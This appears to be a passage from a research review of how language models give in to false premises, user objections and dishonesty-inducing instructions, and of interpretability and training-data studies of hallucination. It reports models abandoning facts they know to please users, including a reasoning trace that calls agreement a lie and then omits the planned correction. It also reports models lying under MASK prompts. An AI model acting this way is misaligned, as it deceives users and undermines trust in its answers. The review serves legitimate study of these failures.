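
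Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, scoring each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0. A score of 0, which the researchers call collapse, requires the model to assert the false premise in its own voice and without conditions. A human checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 88.

In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, but it gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its reply, it described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply.

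The table gives the results for 100 questions with false premises. The fourth column of figures is calculated from the others and covers only the questions on which the model initially stated the right position. The last column covers a separate set of 100 questions whose false premise is a stereotype.

| Model | No correction in first reply | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Collapsed after a correct start | Collapsed on stereotypes by turn 25 |
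|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 73% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 97% | 62% |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 84% | 44% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 37% | 57% | 88% | 81% | 62% |

The commercial models nearly always started with the right position, so missing knowledge explains few of their collapses. It may explain more of the collapses in the small Olmo models, which failed to correct 37 of the 100 premises in their first reply. But failing to correct a premise doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, because a model can have learned that the premise is false and still not mention it. The Olmo models were also given only the ten most recent turns, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

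The reasoning traces support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues used another Claude model to check whether the correct fact was still in the trace when the reply collapsed. On the factual questions, it was there in 83% of cases for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 65% for Olmo Think and 50% for Claude. They conclude that the models still had the fact and gave in to please the user. A trace is generated text and may not accurately record how the network produced the reply, but these traces are hard to explain as simple ignorance.

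Every model in the table resisted stereotypes better than it resisted the factual premises. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, developers could train this resistance deliberately. However, the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and the strict definition of collapse excludes some failures. One reply that advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were a thief did not count as a collapse, because it never asserted the stereotype as a fact.

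Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the simulated user never accepts an explanation, however good. The figures for turn 5, already 25% to 51% for the commercial models, are probably a better guide to ordinary use. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of conversations that used fixed scripts and in 50% of those where the simulated user adapted to each reply. Tests with fixed scripts may therefore understate how often a determined person could cause collapse.

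The model's score dropped after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already weakening.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, used fixed objections but tested more models. They gave nine reasoning models 700 four-option multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed with eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", insults, claims of expertise and suggesting a specific wrong option.

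Their counts give the share of initially correct answers that a model changed to a wrong one at least once:

- GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and Grok-3: 5% to 7%
- GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro: 13% to 16%
- Qwen-3: 20%
- DeepSeek-R1: 40%
- Claude 4.5: 52%

The models had answered correctly before each of these switches, so the design mostly rules out ignorance as the cause. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, since a random guess would be right one time in four. In half of the conversations where Claude switched, it later returned to the correct answer and kept it. Suggesting a particular wrong option was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, while a user's claim to be an expert generally had the least effect.

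In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 897 clinical cases that call for a diagnosis and 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. A simulated user objected four times, moving from mild confusion through reassertion and a personal anecdote to open distrust of AI. For each group of models, the table gives the range in the share of answers that remained unchanged after all four objections.

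| Models | Diagnoses kept | Yes, no or maybe answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | 81–94% | 35–50% |
| GPT-5, o4-mini and o3-mini | 83–85% | 12–17% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 39–49% | 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 5–16% | 14–16% |

More than half of the Claude models' diagnoses changed after the first, mildest objection. Real patients do say "I'm a bit confused", so this finding is more relevant to practice than the reaction to an open attack. But Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and limited their replies to 300 tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as judge on part of the data, all the models appeared more resistant to pressure, although the three developers ranked in the same order.

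These percentages include wrong initial answers as well as right ones, so they measure whether models keep their answers more directly than they measure truthfulness. On the research abstracts, a move from "no" to "maybe" also counts as a change, even though it is a much smaller concession than a reversal.

An earlier generation of models had similar weaknesses. Kelley's *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about a paper in Scientific Reports, describes long conversations in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed falsehoods most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which suggests that pressure works better when a model's knowledge is partial or missing. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because the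 researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

Developers rank differently across these experiments. Claude models were the hardest to mislead about films but among the most likely to change a diagnosis or a multiple-choice answer after objections. Gemini models accepted most of the false film scenes and collapsed most often in SPINE, yet they were the best at keeping their diagnoses. The studies used different model versions and settings, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Even so, a model's resistance to one form of pressure is weak evidence that it will resist another.

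### Whether explicit reasoning helps

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice a false premise because they write out intermediate steps before they reply. The most direct comparison is between two Olmo models with the same number of parameters in Tang and colleagues' SPINE. The Think version, which reasons explicitly, collapsed on 88 of the 100 factual questions, almost as many as the Instruct version, which collapsed on 90. On stereotypes, the Think version did worse, with 62 collapses against 44 for the Instruct version.

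Other comparisons favour reasoning, but they are less controlled. Li and colleagues found that eight of their nine reasoning models, all except Claude 4.5, kept to correct answers significantly better than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the only model without explicit reasoning and is older than most of the others, so other improvements in training could explain the gap. In the medical study, OpenAI's reasoning models kept 83% to 85% of their diagnoses and its other models kept at most 49%, but those models also differ in more than reasoning. On HAUNT's Hitler question, DeepSeek Reasoner did worse than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, confirming a scene for 77% of films compared with 69%.

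The SPINE traces suggest why the benefit is so uneven. Reasoning can bring the correct fact into the working text, but the model can still leave it out of the reply. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models' confidence in their answers averaged 96% and had almost no correlation with whether the answers were right, so a developer could not safely use it to decide when a model should keep its answer under pressure.

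### Instructions that give a model a reason to mislead

In all the experiments so far, the user at least appears to believe the falsehood. The MASK benchmark instead gives the model a reason to state something it represents as false. It uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes about a fact, then a prompt that encourages the model to say something different about it.

Suppose a model works for a Sydney tour company whose brochure calls the city Australia's capital, and a customer asks whether that is true. If the model names Canberra when asked neutrally but tells the customer "Sydney", MASK counts it as accurate but dishonest. A model that sincerely names Sydney both times is inaccurate but honest. A test that scored only the reply to the customer would mark both models wrong, without distinguishing the first model's lie from the second's mistake.

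MASK has more than 1,500 examples written or checked by people. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, they cover six kinds of pressure. Some involve well-known facts, while others ask for disinformation or invented statistics. When the prompt privately supplies the facts, the benchmark omits the neutral question because the model already has the relevant information.

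Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but often lied when a situation encouraged it. The study tested models available in early 2025, so it does not rule out that later training could improve honesty at any size.

Because MASK compares each statement with the model's own belief, missing knowledge cannot by itself lower the honesty score. Some of the test's examples represent real use better than others. Companies do give chatbots instructions that favour the company, and these could mislead a customer. But a user who asks for disinformation already knows it is false, so a model that writes it may cause harm but does not deceive that user.

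### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Small changes to a prompt can put pressure on a model even without an argument or an instruction. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used questions to which they could show a model had the correct answer, and found that such changes could still lead it to a wrong one, sometimes given with high certainty. Such errors occurred consistently across models and datasets.

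This is a problem for remedies that depend on a model's uncertainty. Suppose a changed prompt leads a model to name Sydney as Australia's capital with 95% confidence. If the model is instructed to answer only above 90% confidence, with nine points deducted for an error, it will answer and lose the points. Abstention cannot prevent the mistake because the confidence figure gives no sign of it. Simhi and colleagues report that these errors are a challenge for existing methods of reducing hallucinations.

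The finding also makes it harder to say whether a model knows a fact, because a model that answers correctly under one wording may not do so under another. Researchers who check knowledge with a single neutral question can therefore mistake sensitivity to wording for the effect of pressure from a user. Asking the neutral question in several forms would reduce this risk.

### Refusing valid corrections

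The closest evidence on whether models accept good corrections comes from the research abstracts in Kim and colleagues' study, where the researchers separated correct initial answers from incorrect ones. GPT-5 changed 88% of its correct answers by the fourth objection but only 68% of its incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 was about five times as likely to keep an incorrect answer as a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model with the opposite pattern.

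Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models defend wrong answers with more confidence. They also observed that models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, which suggests another possible explanation. A vague answer gives the user less to attack, so if many of the wrong answers were "maybe", they would last longer because they were vague rather than because they were wrong. The objections were also generic challenges to whatever the model had said, without the evidence a good correction would contain.

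Other results suggest that models can correct themselves when given another chance. Kelley reports that four of the seven models in the Arizona study (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected all their errors on a second try. MASK includes examples that test whether a model repeats an earlier falsehood when questioned about it, but these test honesty, and the user need not supply a correction.

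Most tests of resistance to pressure would not detect when a model is too stubborn. The simulated user in SPINE is always wrong, Li and colleagues challenge only correct answers, and the last step of HAUNT presents only scenes that the model has labelled false. A model that rejected every objection would get a perfect score on the follow-up questions in all three. A fairer test would mix baseless objections to right answers with well-supported corrections of wrong ones, and give credit only to a model that could tell them apart.

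## Studies of the network's internal workings

In the experiments on conversational pressure, researchers infer what information a model contains from what it writes. They can also examine the computation that produces the text, to see whether a network that gives a false answer contains some sign that the answer is false or that the network lacks the correct one.

A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and for each token it produces a number, its activity. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to match one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. A feature that is active whenever a model makes an error could be a cause of the error or a by-product. To find out which, researchers change the activity while the model runs and observe the output, a method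 called causal intervention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it normally completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it wrote "Sacramento".

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

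Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to find out why Haiku declines some questions and invents answers to others. When they entered "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but the name of a sport was a likely continuation. When they asked the same thing in the usual chat format, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology as follows:

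1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently in any conversation with a user.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport favour naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply begins "I apologize".

A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan starts the same way, but the features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". In chat, Haiku therefore declines by default unless it recognises the name.

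Most of the interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features' activity far beyond its normal range to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

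The same circuit suggests how Haiku comes to invent an answer. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It did name one for Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, but the paper was "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several features that had responded to Michael Jordan were weakly active for Karpathy too. These recognition features suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku lacked the answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, Haiku declined the Karpathy question as well.

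On this account, a model is more likely to hallucinate about a half-familiar subject than a completely unfamiliar one. That fits OpenAI's remark that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori more easily than one that knows a little. Earlier work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, which used a different technique to find features for known and unknown entities, also supports this account. But the evidence for the detailed circuit comes from a handful of prompts in one model. The researchers traced a simplified copy of the network, got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes.

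### Neurons that predict wrong answers

False familiarity cannot explain why a model would change its answer from Canberra to Sydney, because the model has learned that Canberra is the capital. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a broader cause. They searched six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for individual neurons whose activity predicts a wrong answer, then tested whether the same neurons affect how a model responds to false premises and objections.

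To select the neurons, they put general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection to each model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. For each neuron j, they measured its share of its layer's output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the list of numbers the layer outputs, hⱼ is the part from neuron j, and the bars stand for length. The researchers averaged this share over the words that carried the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and combines the weighted shares into a probability that the answer is wrong. A penalty on the weights pushed nearly all of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons" (hallucination-associated neurons).

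The table shows how few neurons the method selected and how often a classifier based on them told wrong answers from right ones. For comparison, it gives the result for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Selected neurons per 1,000 | TriviaQA: selected / random | Questions about invented things: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78% / 62% | 91% / 81% |
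| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81% / 61% | 87% / 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 77% / 62% | 72% / 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 84% / 65% | 96% / 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70% / 56% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 83% / 68% | 97% / 70% |

Half the TriviaQA test answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions, although their training covered only general knowledge. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine.

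Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activity by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They ran four tests at each setting:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- questions about a supplied text that contains false statements
- an objection to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?")
- harmful requests in wording that people use to get around safety training

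Models generally complied more on all four as the scaling factor rose. The average slope was 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 added about seven to nine points. The rise was not always steady. Gemma-3-4B gave in to objections more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further.

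Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, which they call over-compliance. A model that invents an answer satisfies the user's request for one, much as it satisfies an insistent user by agreeing. If they are right, the invented name for the parliament's doorkeeper and the switch from Canberra to Sydney have a common cause, and one remedy might reduce both. The most persuasive evidence is that the neurons also affect how the model responds to harmful requests, which they would have no obvious reason to do if they only registered missing knowledge.

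The test with false texts is weaker evidence. Its benchmark, FaithEval, marks following the text as correct, so the rise could equally count as greater faithfulness. Strong amplification might also damage a model in general, which could make it abandon correct answers for reasons unrelated to compliance.

To find out when the neurons arise, the researchers applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the six assistants' base models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored well above 0.5 on every base model, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training had also changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Both results suggest that the neurons arise in pretraining, which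 agrees with the pretraining bound of Kalai and his co-authors. The results do not show that compliance also arises in pretraining, because the test on base models measured only whether the neurons predict wrong answers.

### Overlap between the neurons found on different tasks

If a fixed set of neurons drives hallucination, the selection method should find roughly the same set whichever questions it is run on. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this by running the selection separately on questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ-Open (web). They used Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models above, and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B.

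In Gemma, the three runs selected 10, 8 and 4 neurons. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Gemma has 348,160 neurons of this type, so two sets would almost never share four by chance. The sets are clearly related, although most of their neurons differ.

The selection method probably explains much of this. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of at least one neuron outside the set. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and small details of the data can determine which one it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selections ranked near the top.

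Prediction held up much better. On new questions from the same collection, Gemma's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for BioASQ and 0.63 for NQ-Open. Every classifier also beat chance on the collections it had not been trained on, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons and detectable from different small samples of them. One reservation is that Cavus and colleagues graded refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined could count as a hallucination, whereas Gao and colleagues had left such questions out.

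Switching the neurons off had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops are statistically significant. However, the paper reports 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers of Gemma. If that is the accuracy with those neurons switched off, switching off random neurons produces more than half of Gemma's drop. A developer suppressing "hallucination neurons" also would not want accuracy to fall, though the accuracy figures don't show whether some wrong answers became abstentions.

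Cavus and colleagues still found the predictive signal, at least in these two closely related models, but their results count against the idea that one small, identifiable set of neurons is responsible for hallucination. Their work neither confirms nor refutes the compliance claim, because they did not repeat the tests with false premises, objections and harmful requests.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

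Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied abstention more directly, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had an answer. The rest were unanswerable because they concerned an unsolved problem or a future event, the accompanying passage lacked the answer, or a necessary document was missing.

The researchers measured the model's preference just before it wrote its first token. A model calculates its next-token probabilities from scores. Let z_c be the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, and z_a the highest among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and "Insufficient". The margin is:

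Δ = z_c − z_a

The model is inclined to answer when Δ is zero or more and to abstain when Δ is negative. This matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin gives two error rates:

- False commitment is the share of unanswerable questions on which Δ is zero or more.
- False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which Δ is negative.

False commitment differs from the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer. For questions about a passage, it is close to the fabrication rate. The measure can be too strict. According to one passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question was, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B answered, "Labour's key figures did not return." This answer is true and corrects the question's premise, but it counts as a false commitment because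 the model did not abstain.

False commitment averaged 27%, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Δ was still usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The networks therefore distinguished the two kinds of question, but often not enough to bring Δ below zero for the unanswerable ones.

To find where the preference comes from, Nguyen and colleagues divided each network into attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the blocks of neurons that process it. Each component contributes to Δ. The researchers gave each promising component a dial from 0 to 1 and tuned the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close all the dials. The components whose dials withstood this pressure make up the "commit-abstain circuit", typically about 5% of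 the network's components. In the proposed mechanism, components that promote answering build up Δ, mainly in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse it.

The evidence for these roles is mixed. On average, removing the components labelled as favouring abstention changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. But very large effects in Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini raised the average, and in four of the ten models more decisions moved towards abstaining than towards answering. Removing the components labelled as favouring answers also made models answer more, and Δ then separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well. The labelling rule is part of the problem. It compares a component's effect on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component can be labelled as favouring abstention even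 if it pushes towards an answer on both, as the paper's worked example shows.

The researchers also amplified each group of components. The table gives the error rates, in percent, at several amplification factors, where ×1 is the unchanged model. The researchers steered the model only on questions where it had made the error, so rates could fall but not rise above their starting values.

| Model | False commitment ×1 | ×2 | ×3 | ×100 | False abstention ×1 | ×3 | ×100 |
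|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 33.7 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 8B | 22.4 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 47.5 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 4B | 38.0 | 24.7 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 9B | 12.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 38.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
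| Phi-4 mini | 35.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 19.3 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 43.3 | 42.3 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 22.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 12B | 27.9 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 11.9 |

Amplifying the abstention components by a factor of three cut false commitment by more than half in Qwen 4B and Phi-4 mini, but lowered the rate by only just over two points in the two Gemma models. Gemma's errors were also much further from abstention before amplification. On unanswerable questions that the model was inclined to answer, Δ averaged about 11 in the Gemma models and between 1.5 and 3.6 in the others.

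Amplifying the abstention components much more strongly, by a factor of 100, brought false commitment in the eight other models back to or near its starting value. Amplifying the answer components by the same factor almost eliminated false abstention. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the network rescales its signal between layers, so a component amplified this much leaves the others with almost no influence. They infer that the components favouring answers can determine the decision on their own, whereas those favouring abstention can only correct it.

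### Steering and monitoring as remedies

Changing internal activity in this way, known as steering, is an attractive remedy because it needs no retraining, but in these ten models it mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Amplifying the abstention components threefold lowered average false commitment from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Because the two kinds of question were equally common, the share of right decisions barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.4%. Gao and colleagues likewise found that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons they had identified was not enough, because a remedy also has to keep the model useful.

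Monitoring the circuit's activity worked better than changing it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from that activity whether a question was answerable, and it was right 81.4% of the time. False abstention fell to 12.7%. These two figures imply that false commitment fell only to about 24.5%, so most of the gain came from recognising questions that the model had wrongly declined. A developer would still have to get the model to answer those questions, and the study doesn't measure whether its answers would be correct.

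The small network also improved decisions on two datasets it had not trained on, by an average of 6.9 points. However, its training required labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it addresses only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Whether abstention is separate from stored knowledge

These interventions show that a model's tendency to abstain can change while its stored facts stay the same. Haiku had no information about Michael Batkin, yet it switched from declining to answer to inventing a sport when the researchers activated its "known answer" features. Nguyen and colleagues changed decisions in both directions without retraining the models. Developers could therefore, in principle, improve abstention without teaching a model new facts.

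Abstention still depends on knowledge. Haiku declines to answer by default but stops doing so when it recognises a name, and it learns to recognise names in training. More training data could make a person's name familiar without supplying the fact a user wants, in which case this circuit would produce more invented answers. These studies also provide little evidence about a model's ability to keep to an answer it knows. Only Gao and colleagues tested this, with a single scripted objection, and the link they found to hallucination needs independent confirmation.

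Results from small open models may not carry over to the most capable ones. Outside researchers can run these interventions only on models whose weights they have. Anthropic studied its own model, Haiku, but that was a lightweight model released in 2024. The Gemma results show how much the response to steering varies even among models of similar size. The Δ measurement also assumes that a reply's first token reveals the decision. A frontier reasoning model may write pages before it answers, and its reply can still depart from that reasoning, as in SPINE.

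Even among these ten models, size had no simple effect. In four of the five families, the larger model had a lower rate of false commitment, but in three of those four it also declined more answerable questions. For example, Qwen 9B committed falsely on 11% of unanswerable questions, compared with 34% for Qwen 4B, but it wrongly abstained on 45% of answerable ones, compared with 27% for Qwen 4B.

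## Experiments that vary model size and training data

When a company releases a larger model, it usually changes the training data and post-training too, so comparing released models can't isolate the effect of size. Some researchers get closer to isolating it by training models of several sizes themselves, deleting documents from the training text, or comparing sizes within one family. Their experiments mostly use plain questions without pressure from a user, so they mainly test what models know.

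### How often a fact appears in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents related to individual quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 matching documents they read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

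Tests of BLOOM covered open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when about ten thousand were. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test the effect of the documents directly, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large web collection, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had few.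 The deletions removed about 30% of the text and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly worse in general, but the result still suggests that repetition in the training text improves recall.

BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example, and even this smaller figure is thousands of times the size of the largest model they tested. The estimate shows that increasing model size was an inefficient way to learn rare facts in 2022, but it is a poor forecast for models trained differently.

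They didn't expect much from larger text collections either. The same facts were largely common or rare across five collections that different groups had assembled, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another collection of the same kind would therefore mostly repeat facts that were already common.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 16 newer models. Their recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve that depends on model size and on how much literature a topic has. The models' training data wasn't available, so the study used the number of works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a substitute. Newer models tend to have both better training data and more parameters, so this study can't separate the effects of data quality and size.

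### Models trained on a known set of facts

It is hard to know whether a model's training data contained the answer to a question when that data is web text. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In the test, a model received a subject and a relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the training data did not list it for that subject and relation.

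Larger models and longer training produced fewer errors on a fixed set of facts. The largest and longest-trained model was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had been trained on. Its training set contained about 6.5 million facts, only 1% of the full collection. Reaching 5% required a model roughly ten times as large as the usual rule for using computation efficiently recommends, and at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers normally make one or a few.

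Making the model always choose its most probable next token lowered the error rate further, to about 1.5%. But the model then gave fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

For a given model size and number of passes over the data, adding more facts raised the error rate. More data usually improves a model's predictions on ordinary text, which repeats facts and patterns, but every item in this collection was something new to memorise. No model got its error rate below 50% on facts outside the training data, since a model can't work out the name of a song on an album from facts about other albums. Long training eventually raised the error rate on these facts.

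The exact figures may not hold for commercial models, which are much larger and learn from text that states the same fact in many ways. But the experiment measures errors on seen and unseen facts separately, whereas the singleton-rate bound concerns only unseen facts.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to detect

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise their models' wrong answers. The detectors scored lower on the larger models, and the researchers concluded that hallucinations become harder to detect as models grow.

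The score they used may exaggerate this. It depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, and precision falls when errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Here is what happens with 1,000 answers from each of two invented models:

| | Half the answers wrong | 5% of the answers wrong |
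|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

Hron and colleagues state that their score does not depend on how common errors are, but a score based on precision does. They also acknowledge that the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers strongly affected their detectors, and that they did not otherwise adjust for it. Their results show that a warning about a better model's answer is more likely to be a false alarm, which is a problem for developers. It is still unclear whether each remaining error is harder to recognise.

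### Adding facts after pretraining

A developer who wants a model to know something new might continue its training on a small set of chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first put each question to the model many times and sorted the questions into four groups:

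- Highly known: the model's most probable answer was always right.
- Maybe known: its most probable answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: its most probable answer was never right, but a random sample of its answers included a right one.
- Unknown: it never gave the right answer. Asked where Benedict is, for example, it offered Louisiana and New Mexico instead of Hubbard County.

The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the same number of examples from each group. The table shows accuracy on new test questions at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the examples.

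| Examples used for fine-tuning | Highly known questions: stopped early / 50 passes | All questions: stopped early / 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% / 98.4% | 40.5% / 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% / 97.5% | 43.6% / 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% / 73.5% | 39.2% / 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% / 55.8% | 37.5% / 25.8% |

Unknown facts did little harm at first because the model learned them slowly. By the time it had learned them all, it was getting nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. In mixed training sets, the researchers could predict accuracy quite well from the share of the set that the model had learned so far:

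accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share that was known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that was unknown and learned)

Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model's performance about as much as learning from a known one helped it. Performance also fell on types of question that were missing from the fine-tuning data. For instance, teaching the model where places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers, though they tested only one model.

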